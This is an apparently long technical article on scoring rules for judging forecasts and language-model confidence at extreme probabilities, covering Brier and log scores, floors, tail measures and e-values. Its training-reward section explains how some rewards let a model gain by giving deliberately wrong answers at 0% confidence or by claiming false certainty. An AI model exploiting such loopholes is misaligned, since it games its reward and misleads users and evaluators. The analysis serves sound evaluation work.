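The Brier score can rank a forecast of 0% above a more sensible estimate. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) compares forecasts of 0% and 25% for an event with a 10% chance. The squared differences from the true probability are 0.01 and 0.0225, so the 0% forecast gets the better expected score. Jewson calls the 0% forecast a disaster because it rules out an event that happens one time in ten, whereas the 25% forecast is only somewhat too high. Similarly, for an event with a one in 1,000 chance, a forecast of zero beats a forecast of one in 400.

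For an event of probability t, forecasting zero raises the expected Brier score by t² compared with forecasting t, and forecasting p raises it by (p − t)². Forecasting zero therefore scores better than forecasting p whenever p is more than 2t. Serafini and colleagues note the same result for any event with a chance below one half. A language model that is right 99.9% of the time gets a better expected Brier score by claiming complete certainty than by stating 99.7% confidence, because 99.7% implies a 0.3% chance of error, more than twice the true 0.1%.

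Jewson recommends replacing the Brier score with the likelihood, which is the probability a forecaster assigned to the full sequence of outcomes. The log score is the negative logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of forecasts, so it is the same measure on a different scale. If an event with a 10% chance happens once in ten trials, forecasting 25% every time gives a likelihood of 0.25 × 0.75⁹ = 0.019, and forecasting zero every time gives a likelihood of zero.

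The 25% forecast has the higher likelihood only in samples where the event happens at least once, not in every sample as Jewson states. If the event never happens, the forecast of zero has a likelihood of 1 and scores better under both rules. For a one-in-a-thousand event, this is the case in 74% of samples of 300 cases. The log score gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty, but only once the event has occurred.

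Defenders of the Brier score can reply that it is still proper. Neither of Jewson's forecasters gave the true probability of 10%, which would have scored better than either forecast. Every proper score ranks wrong forecasts in some order, and no theorem establishes which order is right. Jewson concedes that the argument rests on intuition, and limits it to people who need to compare forecasts before they know what decisions they will make. People who already know the decision can compare forecasts by the results of acting on them.

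Some decisions depend on the absolute difference. Suppose a model reports 99.9% confidence in answers that are correct 99% of the time, and checking an answer costs $1 and catches any error. If a missed error costs $50, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of error exceeds 2%. The reported chance of error (0.1%) and the true one (1%) are both below that, so the user is right to skip the check and the overconfidence does no harm. If a missed error costs $500, the threshold is 0.2%. The user still skips the check because the reported chance of error is 0.1%, which saves $1 per answer but loses an average of $5 to missed errors.

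Both scores can be understood as averages over many such users, with each user's loss measured as a fraction of the harm a missed error would cause them. If the users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average loss from acting on the wrong probability is half the Brier penalty. If the thresholds are spread evenly in log odds instead, the total loss is proportional to the log penalty. This overconfidence matters to users with thresholds between 0.1% and 1%. Fewer than one user in a hundred falls in that range when thresholds are spread evenly in probability, but when they are spread evenly in log odds, it contains as many users as the range from 1% to about 9%.

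If people will skip checks for serious errors when a model is 99.9% confident, their decision threshold is at an extreme probability, and the log score is closer to what they need. Serafini and colleagues likewise suggest that the log score may suit an earthquake alarm, where overconfidence could lead to deaths, and that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

### Drawbacks of the log score

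The log score's sensitivity causes three practical problems. The most obvious is that one wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes the average infinite, whatever else the model gets right. Human forecasters sometimes claim certainty too. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters stayed at 100% before the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, while the market put the chance of a rate cut in the low 90s. The Fed cut rates, so the 100% forecast was perfect under both scores. If the Fed had not cut rates, that forecast would have had an infinite log score and a Brier score of 1, compared with a Brier score of about 0.85 for a forecast of 92%.

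A finite average log score can also depend almost entirely on one answer. If a model gives 1,000 answers at 99.99% confidence and gets one wrong, that error adds 0.0092 to its average log score, and the other 999 answers together add 0.0001. The model may then rank first or last depending on whether the test included that question. Serafini and colleagues mention this sensitivity to a few observations as a known weakness of likelihood-based comparisons of earthquake forecasts.

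Errors in the answer key may also decide which model gets the better log score. Suppose two models are each right 99.9% of the time, but one reports 99.9% confidence and the other 99%. With a perfect answer key, the calibrated model's log score is better by 0.0067. If 1% of the key is wrong, each model's apparent error rate rises to 1.1%, and the calibrated model's score is worse by 0.016.

This reversal also occurs under the Brier score, where the calibrated model leads by 0.000081 with the perfect key and trails by 0.000099 with the faulty one. But these amounts are too small to affect a model's overall result on a mixed test, whereas a log penalty of 0.016 is nearly as large as the penalty for saying 60% about every coin toss. The Brier score resists key errors in the tail for the same reason that it misses overconfidence there. A tester who uses the log score at extreme confidence should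 therefore read the few questions that contribute most to it and also check a sample of the rest, because re-checking only apparent errors would introduce bias.

### Limiting the penalty

Testers often avoid infinite scores by setting a floor on the probability, but this makes the score improper. If the model gave the actual outcome a probability below, say, 0.1%, they score it as if it had given 0.1%, so the penalty never exceeds 6.9.

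*AlphaBet*, the forecasting study that tells its model not to answer 0 or 1, proves this with a counterexample in which an event has a 0.05% chance, the floor is 0.1%, and one forecaster says 0.05% while another says 0%.

- If the event happens, the floor applies to both, and each scores 6.9.
- If it doesn't happen, the honest forecaster scores 0.0005 and the other scores zero.

The false claim of impossibility is never worse than the truth and is nearly always slightly better.

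*AlphaBet* proves that the floored score rewards false certainty about events less likely than the floor, but the same problem affects some events above it. At a true chance of 0.2%, twice the floor, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.0144, while a claim of impossibility gets 0.0138 (lower is better). An honest forecast scores better only when the true chance exceeds about 2.7 times the floor (the exact multiple is close to e, the base of natural logarithms). With a floor of 0.1%, a model that is between 99.73% and 100% sure therefore does best by claiming 100%. This means the floored score rewards false certainty over most of the range that a test of 99.9% confidence is meant to examine.

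The remedy is to limit the forecast itself before looking at the outcome. If the tester raises every probability below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowers every probability above 99.9% to 99.9%, a forecast of 0% receives a penalty of 0.001 even when the event doesn't happen. The score is then proper, so misreporting a probability brings no expected gain. But it can't distinguish 99.9% from 99.99% or 100%, so the limit has to be beyond the highest confidence level under test.

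The log score also depends on the limit. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers at 100% confidence and ten are wrong. With a limit of 99.9%, each error scores 6.9 and the average log score is 0.0079. With a limit of 99.9999%, each error scores 13.8 and the average is 0.0138. Log scores computed with different limits aren't comparable, so a published score should be accompanied by the limit and the number of answers it affected.

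### Too few earthquakes for either score

Serafini and colleagues tested how much the choice of score matters when events are rare. Earthquake forecasters divide a region into a grid and give each cell a probability of at least one earthquake above a certain size. The study's simplest comparison uses 10,000 cells, all equally likely to have such an earthquake. One forecast gives each cell a probability of 0.001 and the other gives a third of that, so they predict about 10 and 3.3 cells with earthquakes.

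When each of two forecasts gives every cell the same probability, the number of active cells is the only feature of the outcomes that affects the difference between their scores. Serafini and colleagues therefore calculated an exact 95% interval for the true rate and converted it into an interval for the expected score difference. They declared a winner only if the second interval excluded zero.

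Under the Brier score, the higher forecast wins only if there are more than 12 active cells, and the lower one wins only if there are fewer than 2. Under the log score, the upper limit is 11. The upper limits differ because the forecasts tie at 6.7 active cells under the Brier score, midway between their predictions, and at 6.1 under the log score.

| True chance per cell | Score | Right forecast wins | No verdict | Wrong forecast wins |
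|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Brier | 21% | 79% | 0.05% |
| 0.001 | Log | 30% | 70% | 0.05% |
| A third of 0.001 | Brier | 15% | 85% | Almost never |
| A third of 0.001 | Log | 15% | 85% | Almost never |

The log score has a small advantage when the higher forecast is right, but the comparison is usually inconclusive under either score, even though one forecast is three times the other. Switching scores can't solve this, because both use the same count of active cells. The Brier score would need a grid of roughly 60,000 cells to identify the higher forecast four times in five when it is right. Serafini and colleagues recommend doing this kind of calculation before collecting observations, to find out whether the expected amount of data could separate the forecasts.

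The same reasoning applies to a language model that gives 10,000 answers at a single confidence level. The number of errors is the only evidence of whether 99.9% or 99.97% better matches the model's accuracy. The difference between the scores for those two levels is larger under the log score than under the Brier score, but it also varies more by chance.

The choice between proper and improper scores matters much more than the choice between the Brier and log scores. Serafini and colleagues mainly examined the parimutuel gambling score, which earthquake researchers had used to rank forecasts. It treats each probability as a bet and rewards forecasters according to how their bets compare with the average. They prove that it is improper whenever three or more forecasts compete. It is proper for two forecasts that compete directly, but not when each is compared separately with a reference forecast.

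In the example, the reference forecast was 0.005, five times the true chance. The higher of the two competing forecasts was exactly right but almost never won, while the lower one won 33% of the time. When the reference is too high and most cells have no event, the most profitable bet is that nothing will happen. A leaderboard that scored models against the average entrant in this way could encourage false claims of near-certainty.

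In a more realistic test, Serafini and colleagues treated an existing five-year forecast for 8,993 cells in Italy as the truth, so the true probability varied from cell to cell. Dividing every probability by a thousand gave a better expected Brier score than multiplying them all by four, but a worse expected log score.

### Mixing tail and mid-range questions

The Brier score and the log score usually agree when every answer in a test has the same stated confidence. They are most likely to disagree when the tester averages extreme and ordinary predictions together, because they give different weight to mistakes on extreme predictions relative to mistakes on ordinary ones.

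Suppose half the questions in a test have a true probability of 50% and the other half have a true probability of 99%. Model A assigns the true probability to the first half but 99.9% to the second. Model B assigns the true probability to the second half but 55% to the first.

| | Average Brier cost | Average log cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (99.9% instead of 99%) | 0.00004 | 0.0070 |
| Model B (55% instead of 50%) | 0.00125 | 0.0025 |

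Model A is better by a factor of 30 on the Brier score, and Model B is better by a factor of almost three on the log score. The models would tie on the Brier score if Model B assigned 50.9% instead of 50%, and on the log score if it assigned 58.3%. More questions would not resolve the disagreement, because the models have different faults and the scores weight those faults differently.

A forecasting benchmark with one headline Brier score therefore mostly tests mid-range questions, even if half its questions are nearly settled. A headline log score would give the tail more weight, but a few surprising outcomes could then decide the ranking. Reporting the tail separately, with its number of predictions and errors, is more informative, using the measures in the next section. Within the tail, the number of errors then matters much more than the choice of score.

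### Using a score as a training reward

When a score becomes a training reward, its properties affect how the model behaves. Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so the model has no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose an alternative called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence p, and receives

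reward = c − (p − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second part is the Brier score with its sign reversed.

Damani and colleagues prove that under RLCR, a model can't increase its expected reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, even though this gets a perfect score on the calibration part of the reward. If an answer has probability t of being right, the best confidence to state is t, and the expected reward is then t − t(1 − t) = t². This is zero for a deliberately wrong answer and rises with t, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

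Replacing the Brier score with the log score removes this guarantee. The expected reward for an honest model becomes

t + t ln t + (1 − t) ln(1 − t)

For an answer with an even chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a reward of zero, so the model does better by giving one unless its best answer has more than about a 65% chance of being right. Increasing the reward for correctness reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. With a reward of 10 for a right answer, a deliberately wrong answer is better only when the best answer has less than about one chance in 8,000 of being right. Damani and colleagues show that the guarantee does hold for any bounded proper score, as long as the reward for correctness is large enough relative to the bound.

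The RLCR experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. On HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, ordinary training gave an accuracy of 63.0% and an ECE of 0.37, while RLCR gave 62.1% and 0.03. On mathematics, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The benefit partly carried over to six other question sets, where the HotpotQA-trained model had an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. These are large improvements, but ECE with ten bins gives almost no information about calibration at extreme confidence levels, and a model that is right on 62% of questions has few answers that merit 99.9% confidence.

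The RLCR reward gives little reason to expect good calibration at extreme confidence levels. A model trained with RLCR that reports 99.9% confidence when its accuracy is 99% loses 0.000081 in expected reward, which it could make up by getting one more answer right in about 24,000. Reporting 99.9% also earns slightly more than reporting 99% whenever the answer is right, which happens 99 times in 100, so only the one wrong answer favors the lower number. This weak incentive may help explain why the model that Wang, Luo and colleagues trained with a Brier-based reward kept using the same few confidence values.

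A log score with the two-sided limit described above could strengthen the pressure to distinguish 99% from 99.9%. Limits of 0.1% and 99.9% bound the calibration part of the reward, so a reward of 7 for each right answer would be enough to keep sabotage from increasing the total. Relative to the reward for correctness, the average penalty for saying 99.9% when 99% is accurate would then be about 25 times as large as under RLCR. The evidence would still accumulate slowly, since the average difference in reward between the two statements reaches twice its standard error only after about 2,000 answers (20 errors) with the Brier score and 1,100 answers (11 errors) with the log score.

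Even a proper score can stop rewarding honest probabilities if the training algorithm rescales it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, samples several responses to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The standard version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *AlphaBet* proves that, in large groups, this division changes the probability that the model learns to report. Training behaves as if each outcome's probability had been divided by the sum of a small constant and the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs.

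The distortion can be severe near 100%. Suppose an event has a 99% chance, and half of a model's sampled forecasts say 99% and half say 99.9%. The standard deviation of their Brier rewards is only 0.00005 if the event happens, but 0.009 if it doesn't. If we ignore the small constant, the formula in *AlphaBet* implies that training will push the model as if the true chance were 99.994%. This would turn a small overstatement into a much larger one, even though the underlying score is proper. *AlphaBet* therefore drops the division. In its experiments, keeping the division made the probability scores worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

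## Using measures aimed at the tail

A Brier or log score averaged over a whole test gives little information about the tail, so the tail needs its own measures. The simplest measure compares the number of errors with the number the stated confidence implies.

### Counting errors beyond a cut-off

The tester fixes a cut-off before seeing any results, for example a stated confidence of 99% or more, and keeps every answer that meets it. Each answer's implied chance of error is one minus its stated confidence, and the sum of these chances is the expected number of errors. The observed-to-expected ratio is the actual number of errors divided by the expected number. A ratio of 1 means that the model is calibrated on average across these answers, and a higher ratio means that it is overconfident.

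Suppose 5,000 answers pass the cut-off and their stated confidence implies an average error rate of 0.3%, or 15 expected errors. If 45 answers are wrong, the ratio of observed to expected errors is 3. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, the exact 95% interval for a count of 45 is 32.8 to 60.2. Dividing by 15 gives an interval of about 2.2 to 4.0 for the ratio. A calibrated model would make 45 or more errors in fewer than one in a billion such tests, even though the gap between confidence and accuracy is only 0.6 percentage points.

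The ratio means little without its interval. With 500 answers and 1.5 expected errors, four errors would give a similar ratio of 2.7, but the interval would run from 0.7 to 6.8. The interval accounts only for chance, not for errors in the answer key, which can also inflate the ratio.

For event forecasts, the same count can include probabilities near zero. An event that the model gave a 0.2% chance adds 0.002 to the expected number of surprises, and 1 to the observed number if it happens.

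### Diagrams for the tail

A single ratio can hide differences within the tail. The 5,000 answers might break down like this:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Errors expected | Errors seen | Ratio (95% interval) | Log odds of stated confidence | Log odds of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,000 | 10 | 18 | 1.8 (1.1–2.8) | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 99.8% | 2,000 | 4 | 15 | 3.8 (2.1–6.2) | 6.2 | 4.9 |
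| 99.95% | 2,000 | 1 | 12 | 12 (6.2–21) | 7.6 | 5.1 |

On an ordinary reliability diagram, all three points would lie less than one percentage point below the diagonal, and the 99% group would look the worst. With log odds on both axes, the points lie 0.6, 1.3 and 2.5 units below the diagonal in order of increasing confidence, so the 99% group looks the best. A gap of 2.3 units means that the model understates its error rate tenfold. The model's overconfidence grows with its confidence because its answers at 99.95% are hardly more accurate than those at 99.8%.

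Each point needs a vertical bar showing the exact interval for accuracy. For the 99.95% group, the bar runs from 4.5 to 5.8, well below 7.6, the log odds of 99.95%. If a group has no errors, the log odds of its accuracy are infinite, so the tester should draw only the bar, with an arrow pointing upwards. For 2,000 answers without an error, the bar would start at about 6.3 and cross the diagonal, so the result would be compatible with 99.95% confidence.

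Answers with a stated confidence of exactly 100% cannot be plotted on the horizontal axis, so they need a separate column. This can affect much of the tail, because Michael and colleagues found that models tend to round their confidence to the nearest 5%. A model that always did so would have no values between 95% and 100%.

When a model uses many different confidence values, the tester has to group them, and the choice of groups can decide the result. In *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022) examined a standard calibration test that compares expected and observed counts, usually in ten bins. They applied it to predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan, drawing the bins in 80 reasonable ways. For one set of predictions, the p-values ranged from 0 to 0.91, so an analyst could have reported either overwhelming evidence of miscalibration or none.

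Cumulative-difference plots avoid bins. The tester sorts the answers from least to most confident and keeps a running total. For every answer, the tester subtracts the chance of error implied by its stated confidence, then adds 1 if the answer is wrong. The plotted line stays roughly level where the model is calibrated and climbs where it is overconfident. In the example, the total reaches 8 after the first 1,000 answers, 19 after 3,000 and 30 at the end.

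Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues use right answers instead of errors, divide by the number of predictions, and summarise the plot by its greatest distance from zero. If the predictions are calibrated, this distance averages about 1.25 standard deviations of the final total in a large sample. The standard deviation here is 3.9 errors, so the greatest distance for a calibrated model would typically be about five errors, not 30.

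Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues tried both kinds of diagram on an image classifier's predictions for 1.28 million pictures. Only the cumulative plot made it easy to see that predictions with a confidence of at least 97%, a third of the total, were well calibrated. The pictures came from a standard training set, so the result is better evidence about the plot than about the classifier's calibration on new pictures.

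The slope of a cumulative-difference plot is still an absolute gap in error rates. In the example, the line is steepest among the 99% answers, where the ratio of observed to expected errors is lowest. Plotting cumulative observed errors against cumulative expected errors makes the slope equal to that ratio, which rises from 1.8 to 12. Answers with the same stated confidence should be in random order, so that the order of the questions doesn't create a pattern.

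### Slope and intercept

Another approach fits a straight line to the log odds:

log odds of being right = a + b × log odds of stated confidence

A calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. Logistic regression is the usual way to fit the line, and it needs no bins because it works on individual right and wrong answers. Platt scaling uses the same line to correct a model's confidence.

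The intercept shifts the log odds of every prediction by the same amount. If the slope is 1, an intercept of −2.3 means that at every confidence level, the odds of error are ten times what the model's confidence implies. A slope below 1 means confidence is too extreme in both directions, and the effect grows towards the ends of the scale. With a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0, a stated 99.9% has log odds of 6.91. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 4.83, or a probability of about 99.2%.

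| Stated confidence | Actual accuracy at a slope of 0.7 | Actual errors divided by implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.3% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 96.1% | 3.9 |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 7.9 |
| 99.99% | 99.84% | 16 |

In the tail, each extra nine of confidence roughly doubles the factor by which the model understates its error rate. The last two rows are reliable only if one straight line fits the whole scale, and answers with mid-range confidence usually determine that line, as they do in temperature scaling. When a model is close to calibrated and the intercept is fixed at 0, one answer at 90% confidence carries as much information about the slope as nine answers at 99.9%, or about 50 at 99.99%.

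The fitted line can therefore miss a serious fault in the tail. Suppose a model gives 4,000 answers at 90% confidence, and 90% of them are right. It gives another 1,000 at 99.9% confidence, and ten are wrong instead of the expected one. With the intercept fixed at 0, the fitted slope is 0.97, and its 95% interval of about 0.92 to 1.01 includes perfect calibration. The line implies an error rate of 0.13% at 99.9% confidence, but the observed rate is 1%. (A line with a free intercept would fit both groups exactly, but only because there are just two.) The ratio of observed to expected errors at 99.9% confidence is 10, and its 95% interval of 4.8 to 18 excludes 1, the value for perfect calibration.

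A slope fitted only to the tail avoids this problem, but it depends on very few errors. It is safer to use the slope to describe the whole scale, and then compare the number of errors it predicts in the tail with the number observed.

### Weighted scores

The error count describes one model. To compare two models on the same questions, the tester needs a proper scoring rule and can choose one that gives more weight to the tail.

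Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, explain that every proper scoring rule, like the Brier and log scores, averages the losses of users with different decision thresholds. Imagine a user who relies on an answer only if the model's confidence exceeds c. Relying on a wrong answer costs this user c, and failing to rely on a right one costs 1 − c. A weight w(c) sets how much the threshold c matters. For an answer given with confidence p, the total penalty is

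- if the answer is wrong, the integral of c × w(c) from 0 to p
- if the answer is right, the integral of (1 − c) × w(c) from p to 1

The beta family uses the weight

w(c) = c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1)

Setting α and β to 1 gives half the Brier score, and as both approach 0, the score approaches the log score.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) applies this family to language models that carry out multi-step tasks and state a probability of success at each step. Besides the Brier and log scores, it uses α = 2 and β = 4, which it describes as a way to emphasise overconfident predictions of success. But the weight is then c(1 − c)³, which almost vanishes near 100%, so the score penalises overconfidence at moderate levels and hardly penalises it in the tail. Under this score, the expected penalty for saying 60% about a coin toss is more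 than 40 million times the penalty for saying 99.9% when the true probability is 99%. Under the Brier score, the ratio is about 120.

Threshold weighting is more direct. The tester gives no weight to thresholds outside the range of interest, such as 99% to 99.99%, and uses the log score's weight inside it. The penalties are then as follows:

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong |
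|---|---|---|
| 99% or less | 0.010 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 0.0009 | 2.3 |
| 99.99% or more | 0 | 4.6 |

This score ranks models exactly as the ordinary log score would if the tester raised every confidence below 99% to 99% and lowered every confidence above 99.99% to 99.99%. It is proper, but it doesn't distinguish a confidence of 60% from one of 95%.

The range reflects a judgement about how bad a missed error is compared with a check. This one covers users for whom missing an error is between 100 and 10,000 times as bad as making a check. A tester who can't say which ratios matter has no good reason to prefer one weight to another, and the choice can change the ranking. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared a wide variety of proper scores on forecasts of world events and found that conclusions about the forecasters varied greatly.

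### The forecaster's dilemma

The weight in a proper score may depend on the threshold but not on the outcome. For example, judging forecasters of rare events only on the occasions when those events occurred rewards forecasters who overstate the risk.

Suppose 10,000 events each have a 0.1% chance and ten happen. An honest forecaster gives every event 0.1%, and an alarmist gives every one 20%.

| Forecasts scored | Honest log score | Alarmist log score | Honest Brier score | Alarmist Brier score |
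|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ten events that happened | 6.9 | 1.6 | 0.998 | 0.64 |
| All 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.22 | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The alarmist scores much better on the ten events that happened, and someone who gave every event 100% would get a perfect score on those ten. Over all 10,000 events, the honest forecaster scores far better.

In a simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015), an ideal forecaster predicted a quantity by making the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" added a large constant to each of those forecasts. The extremist's average error was 2.51, compared with 0.64 for the ideal forecaster. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.16 compared with 1.35.

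One of their real examples is the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the failure to warn the public, though the scientists were later acquitted. A forecaster who expects scrutiny only after disasters has a reason to keep predicting them. The same bias arises in routine work. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that questions its sales forecasts only on days when it runs out of strawberries.

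Selecting by stated probability doesn't have this effect. Calibration is defined for each stated probability, so a calibrated model's predictions should come true at the stated rate in any group chosen by that probability. In the example, the honest forecaster's predictions below 1% imply ten events, and ten happened. The alarmist made no predictions below 1%, and the alarmist's predictions at 20% imply 2,000 events, but only ten happened.

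Reports on language models use both kinds of selection. Sánchez selected by outcome and found that 72% of wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more. A perfectly calibrated model that gave every answer 99% confidence would score 100% on that measure. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) instead measures the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong, which was 15% for GPT-4o and 49% for the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models. The study counts only expressions of absolute or near-absolute certainty as strong, so these error rates are evidence of overconfidence.

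Selecting questions by stated probability can still mislead when comparing two models. If each model is scored on its own tail, the two are scored on different questions, and one may have given extreme probabilities only on the easiest ones. If both are scored on the questions where model A assigned its answer a probability of 99.9%, a calibrated but less accurate model B will look underconfident, because A's confidence selects questions that are easier than B's own probabilities indicate. A threshold-weighted score over all the questions avoids both problems.

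### Forecasts of quantities

Some extreme predictions concern amounts, such as a cost that a project has only a 0.1% chance of exceeding. This is the 99.9% quantile of the forecast. Pinball loss scores a single quantile. If the quantile level is τ, the forecast is q and the outcome is y, the loss is

- τ × (y − q) if the outcome is at or above the forecast
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below

For a forecast of the 99.9% quantile, the penalty is 9.99 million if the outcome is $10 million above the forecast and only 0.01 million if it is $10 million below. These unequal penalties make the true quantile the best forecast on average. Data are still scarce, since even 1,000 projects should produce only about one outcome above that quantile.

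The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, then

CRPS = the integral over all z of (F(z) − 1 if y ≤ z, or F(z) − 0 if y > z)²

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be z or less?", added up over every possible z. A threshold-weighted version multiplies each term by a weight w(z), which can be zero below some high value. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this weighting restored the correct ranking, with scores of 0.018 for the ideal forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist (lower is better). *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) favors threshold weighting over quantile weighting because it focuses on particular outcomes, such as heavy rain, rather than on parts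 of each forecast.

Weighting doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell forecasts apart. When Lerch and colleagues compared a true distribution with a false one, tests based on the ordinary log score were often more powerful than those based on weighted scores. They explain this by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that the likelihood ratio gives the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions. But *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) found cases where threshold-weighted scores separated forecasts with different tails and unweighted scores did not. Evaluators should therefore choose a weight because some outcomes matter more, without counting on a gain in statistical power.

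No proper score can guarantee that a forecast's tail is right. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) build on a proof that, for any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the true distribution's. They show that using several scores together doesn't help. The result concerns the far end of a continuous distribution, so it is still possible to test whether events given a 0.1% chance happen at that rate.

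Allen and colleagues propose checking two things above a high threshold t:

- **Occurrence.** The number of outcomes above t, divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t, should approach 1 as t rises. This is an observed-to-expected ratio. It uses every forecast, including those for days when nothing happened, so it avoids the forecaster's dilemma.
- **Severity.** For each outcome y above t, the tester calculates (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)), the forecast probability that an excess would be no larger than the one that occurred. These values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are close to 1, the extreme outcomes are larger than the forecasts implied.

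A forecast that passes both checks is called tail calibrated. Both checks are necessary because a forecaster can predict the right number of floods and still badly underestimate their size.

Their main application uses 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. Two of the methods they compared statistically correct the same set of weather simulations. One assumes rainfall follows a logistic distribution, and the other uses a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which is designed for extremes. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better, so a comparison by average score would have favoured it. But its tail was much too light, so it gave too little probability to heavy rain. It decisively failed both checks at 10 and 15 millimetres, roughly the 99th and 99.5th percentiles of rainfall.

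The GEV version did far better, though not perfectly. Its p-values for occurrence were 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04 at thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, and those for severity were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83. The tests assume independent forecasts, but one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations on the same day, so the evidence against the GEV version is probably weaker than the smallest p-values suggest.

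Tail calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives the long-run distribution of rainfall every day is tail calibrated but never warns of a particular storm. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the checks within groups defined by relevant information. For a language model, a tester could group questions by subject or difficulty if each group has enough extreme outcomes.

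### Betting against the model

All the measures so far are applied after a test is finished. When a model is in use, errors arrive one at a time, and the operator wants to know as soon as there is strong enough evidence that the model is overconfident.

An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the model is calibrated. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) explains it as the outcome of a bet. A sceptic starts with $1 and stakes all the money they have on each answer, at odds that are fair if the model's confidence is right. The running likelihood ratio described earlier is the amount of money the sceptic has in a bet of this kind, so the alarm at a ratio of 20 goes off when the sceptic reaches $20.

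Henzi and colleagues give a general formula that extends the bet to answers with different levels of confidence. If the model implies a chance of error e and the sceptic believes it is q, the sceptic's money is multiplied by q/e after an error and by (1 − q)/(1 − e) after a right answer. If the sceptic always bets that errors are three times as common as stated, an error triples the money, and a right answer at 99.9% confidence reduces it by about 0.2%. Over the 5,000 answers in the earlier example, with 45 errors instead of 15, $1 would grow to about $280 million. If the errors and confidence levels were evenly mixed, it would pass $20 after fewer than 800 answers.

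The result depends heavily on the choice of bet. A sceptic who bet on a tenfold understatement in the same example would end with almost nothing, because they would lose more on the right answers than they gained on the errors. The sceptic can avoid this by dividing the dollar among several bets, which is valid because an average of e-values is also an e-value. With 25 cents on each of twofold, threefold, fivefold and tenfold understatements, the total would still reach about $70 million.

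This flexibility makes the test less sensitive. Henzi and colleagues developed a version that learns its bet from part of the data. In simulations, it wrongly rejected calibrated predictions at most 1% of the time, although the permitted rate was 5%, and it detected fewer real faults than the classical test. An exact interval is therefore a better choice for a test of fixed size. Related questions can also cause false alarms, because the bet relies on the stated chance of error still holding after earlier answers are known. The operator should combine a family of related questions into one bet.

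According to *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023), a rising e-value indicates a period of miscalibration, while a falling one means either that the forecasts are calibrated or that the type of miscalibration has changed. An operator could track the e-value to check whether a model became overconfident after an update. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) extends the method to comparing two forecasters' scores, and this test can also be stopped at any time.

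### Choosing measures and reporting them

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How many times more errors does the model make than its extreme confidence implies? | Observed-to-expected ratio with an exact interval |
| At what level of confidence does the fault begin? | Log odds diagram, or a cumulative plot if there are many different values |
| Is the model's confidence too extreme across the whole scale? | Calibration slope and intercept |
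| Which of two models is better for users who act only at very high confidence? | Threshold-weighted score on the same questions |
| Is a forecast of one extreme quantile, such as a worst-case cost, accurate? | Pinball loss |
| Are forecasts of extreme amounts reliable? | Occurrence and severity checks |
| Has a model in use become overconfident? | E-value |

A report on extreme confidence should include at least these figures:

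- the cut-off, and whether the tester fixed it before seeing the results
- the number of answers beyond the cut-off, their share of all answers, and the number of unrelated question families they come from
- the expected and observed numbers of errors, with the ratio and its exact interval
- the same counts for each tenfold band of stated error, such as 1% to 0.1% and 0.1% to 0.01%
- the number of answers at exactly 100%, the number of errors among them, and how the tester treated them
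- the number of apparent errors and of apparently right answers that someone re-checked, and how many grades changed

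## What tests of people and language models have found

In 1977, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein let volunteers state odds as high as a million to one that their answers were right. Even at the highest odds, at least one in ten of those answers was wrong.

### Odds of a million to one

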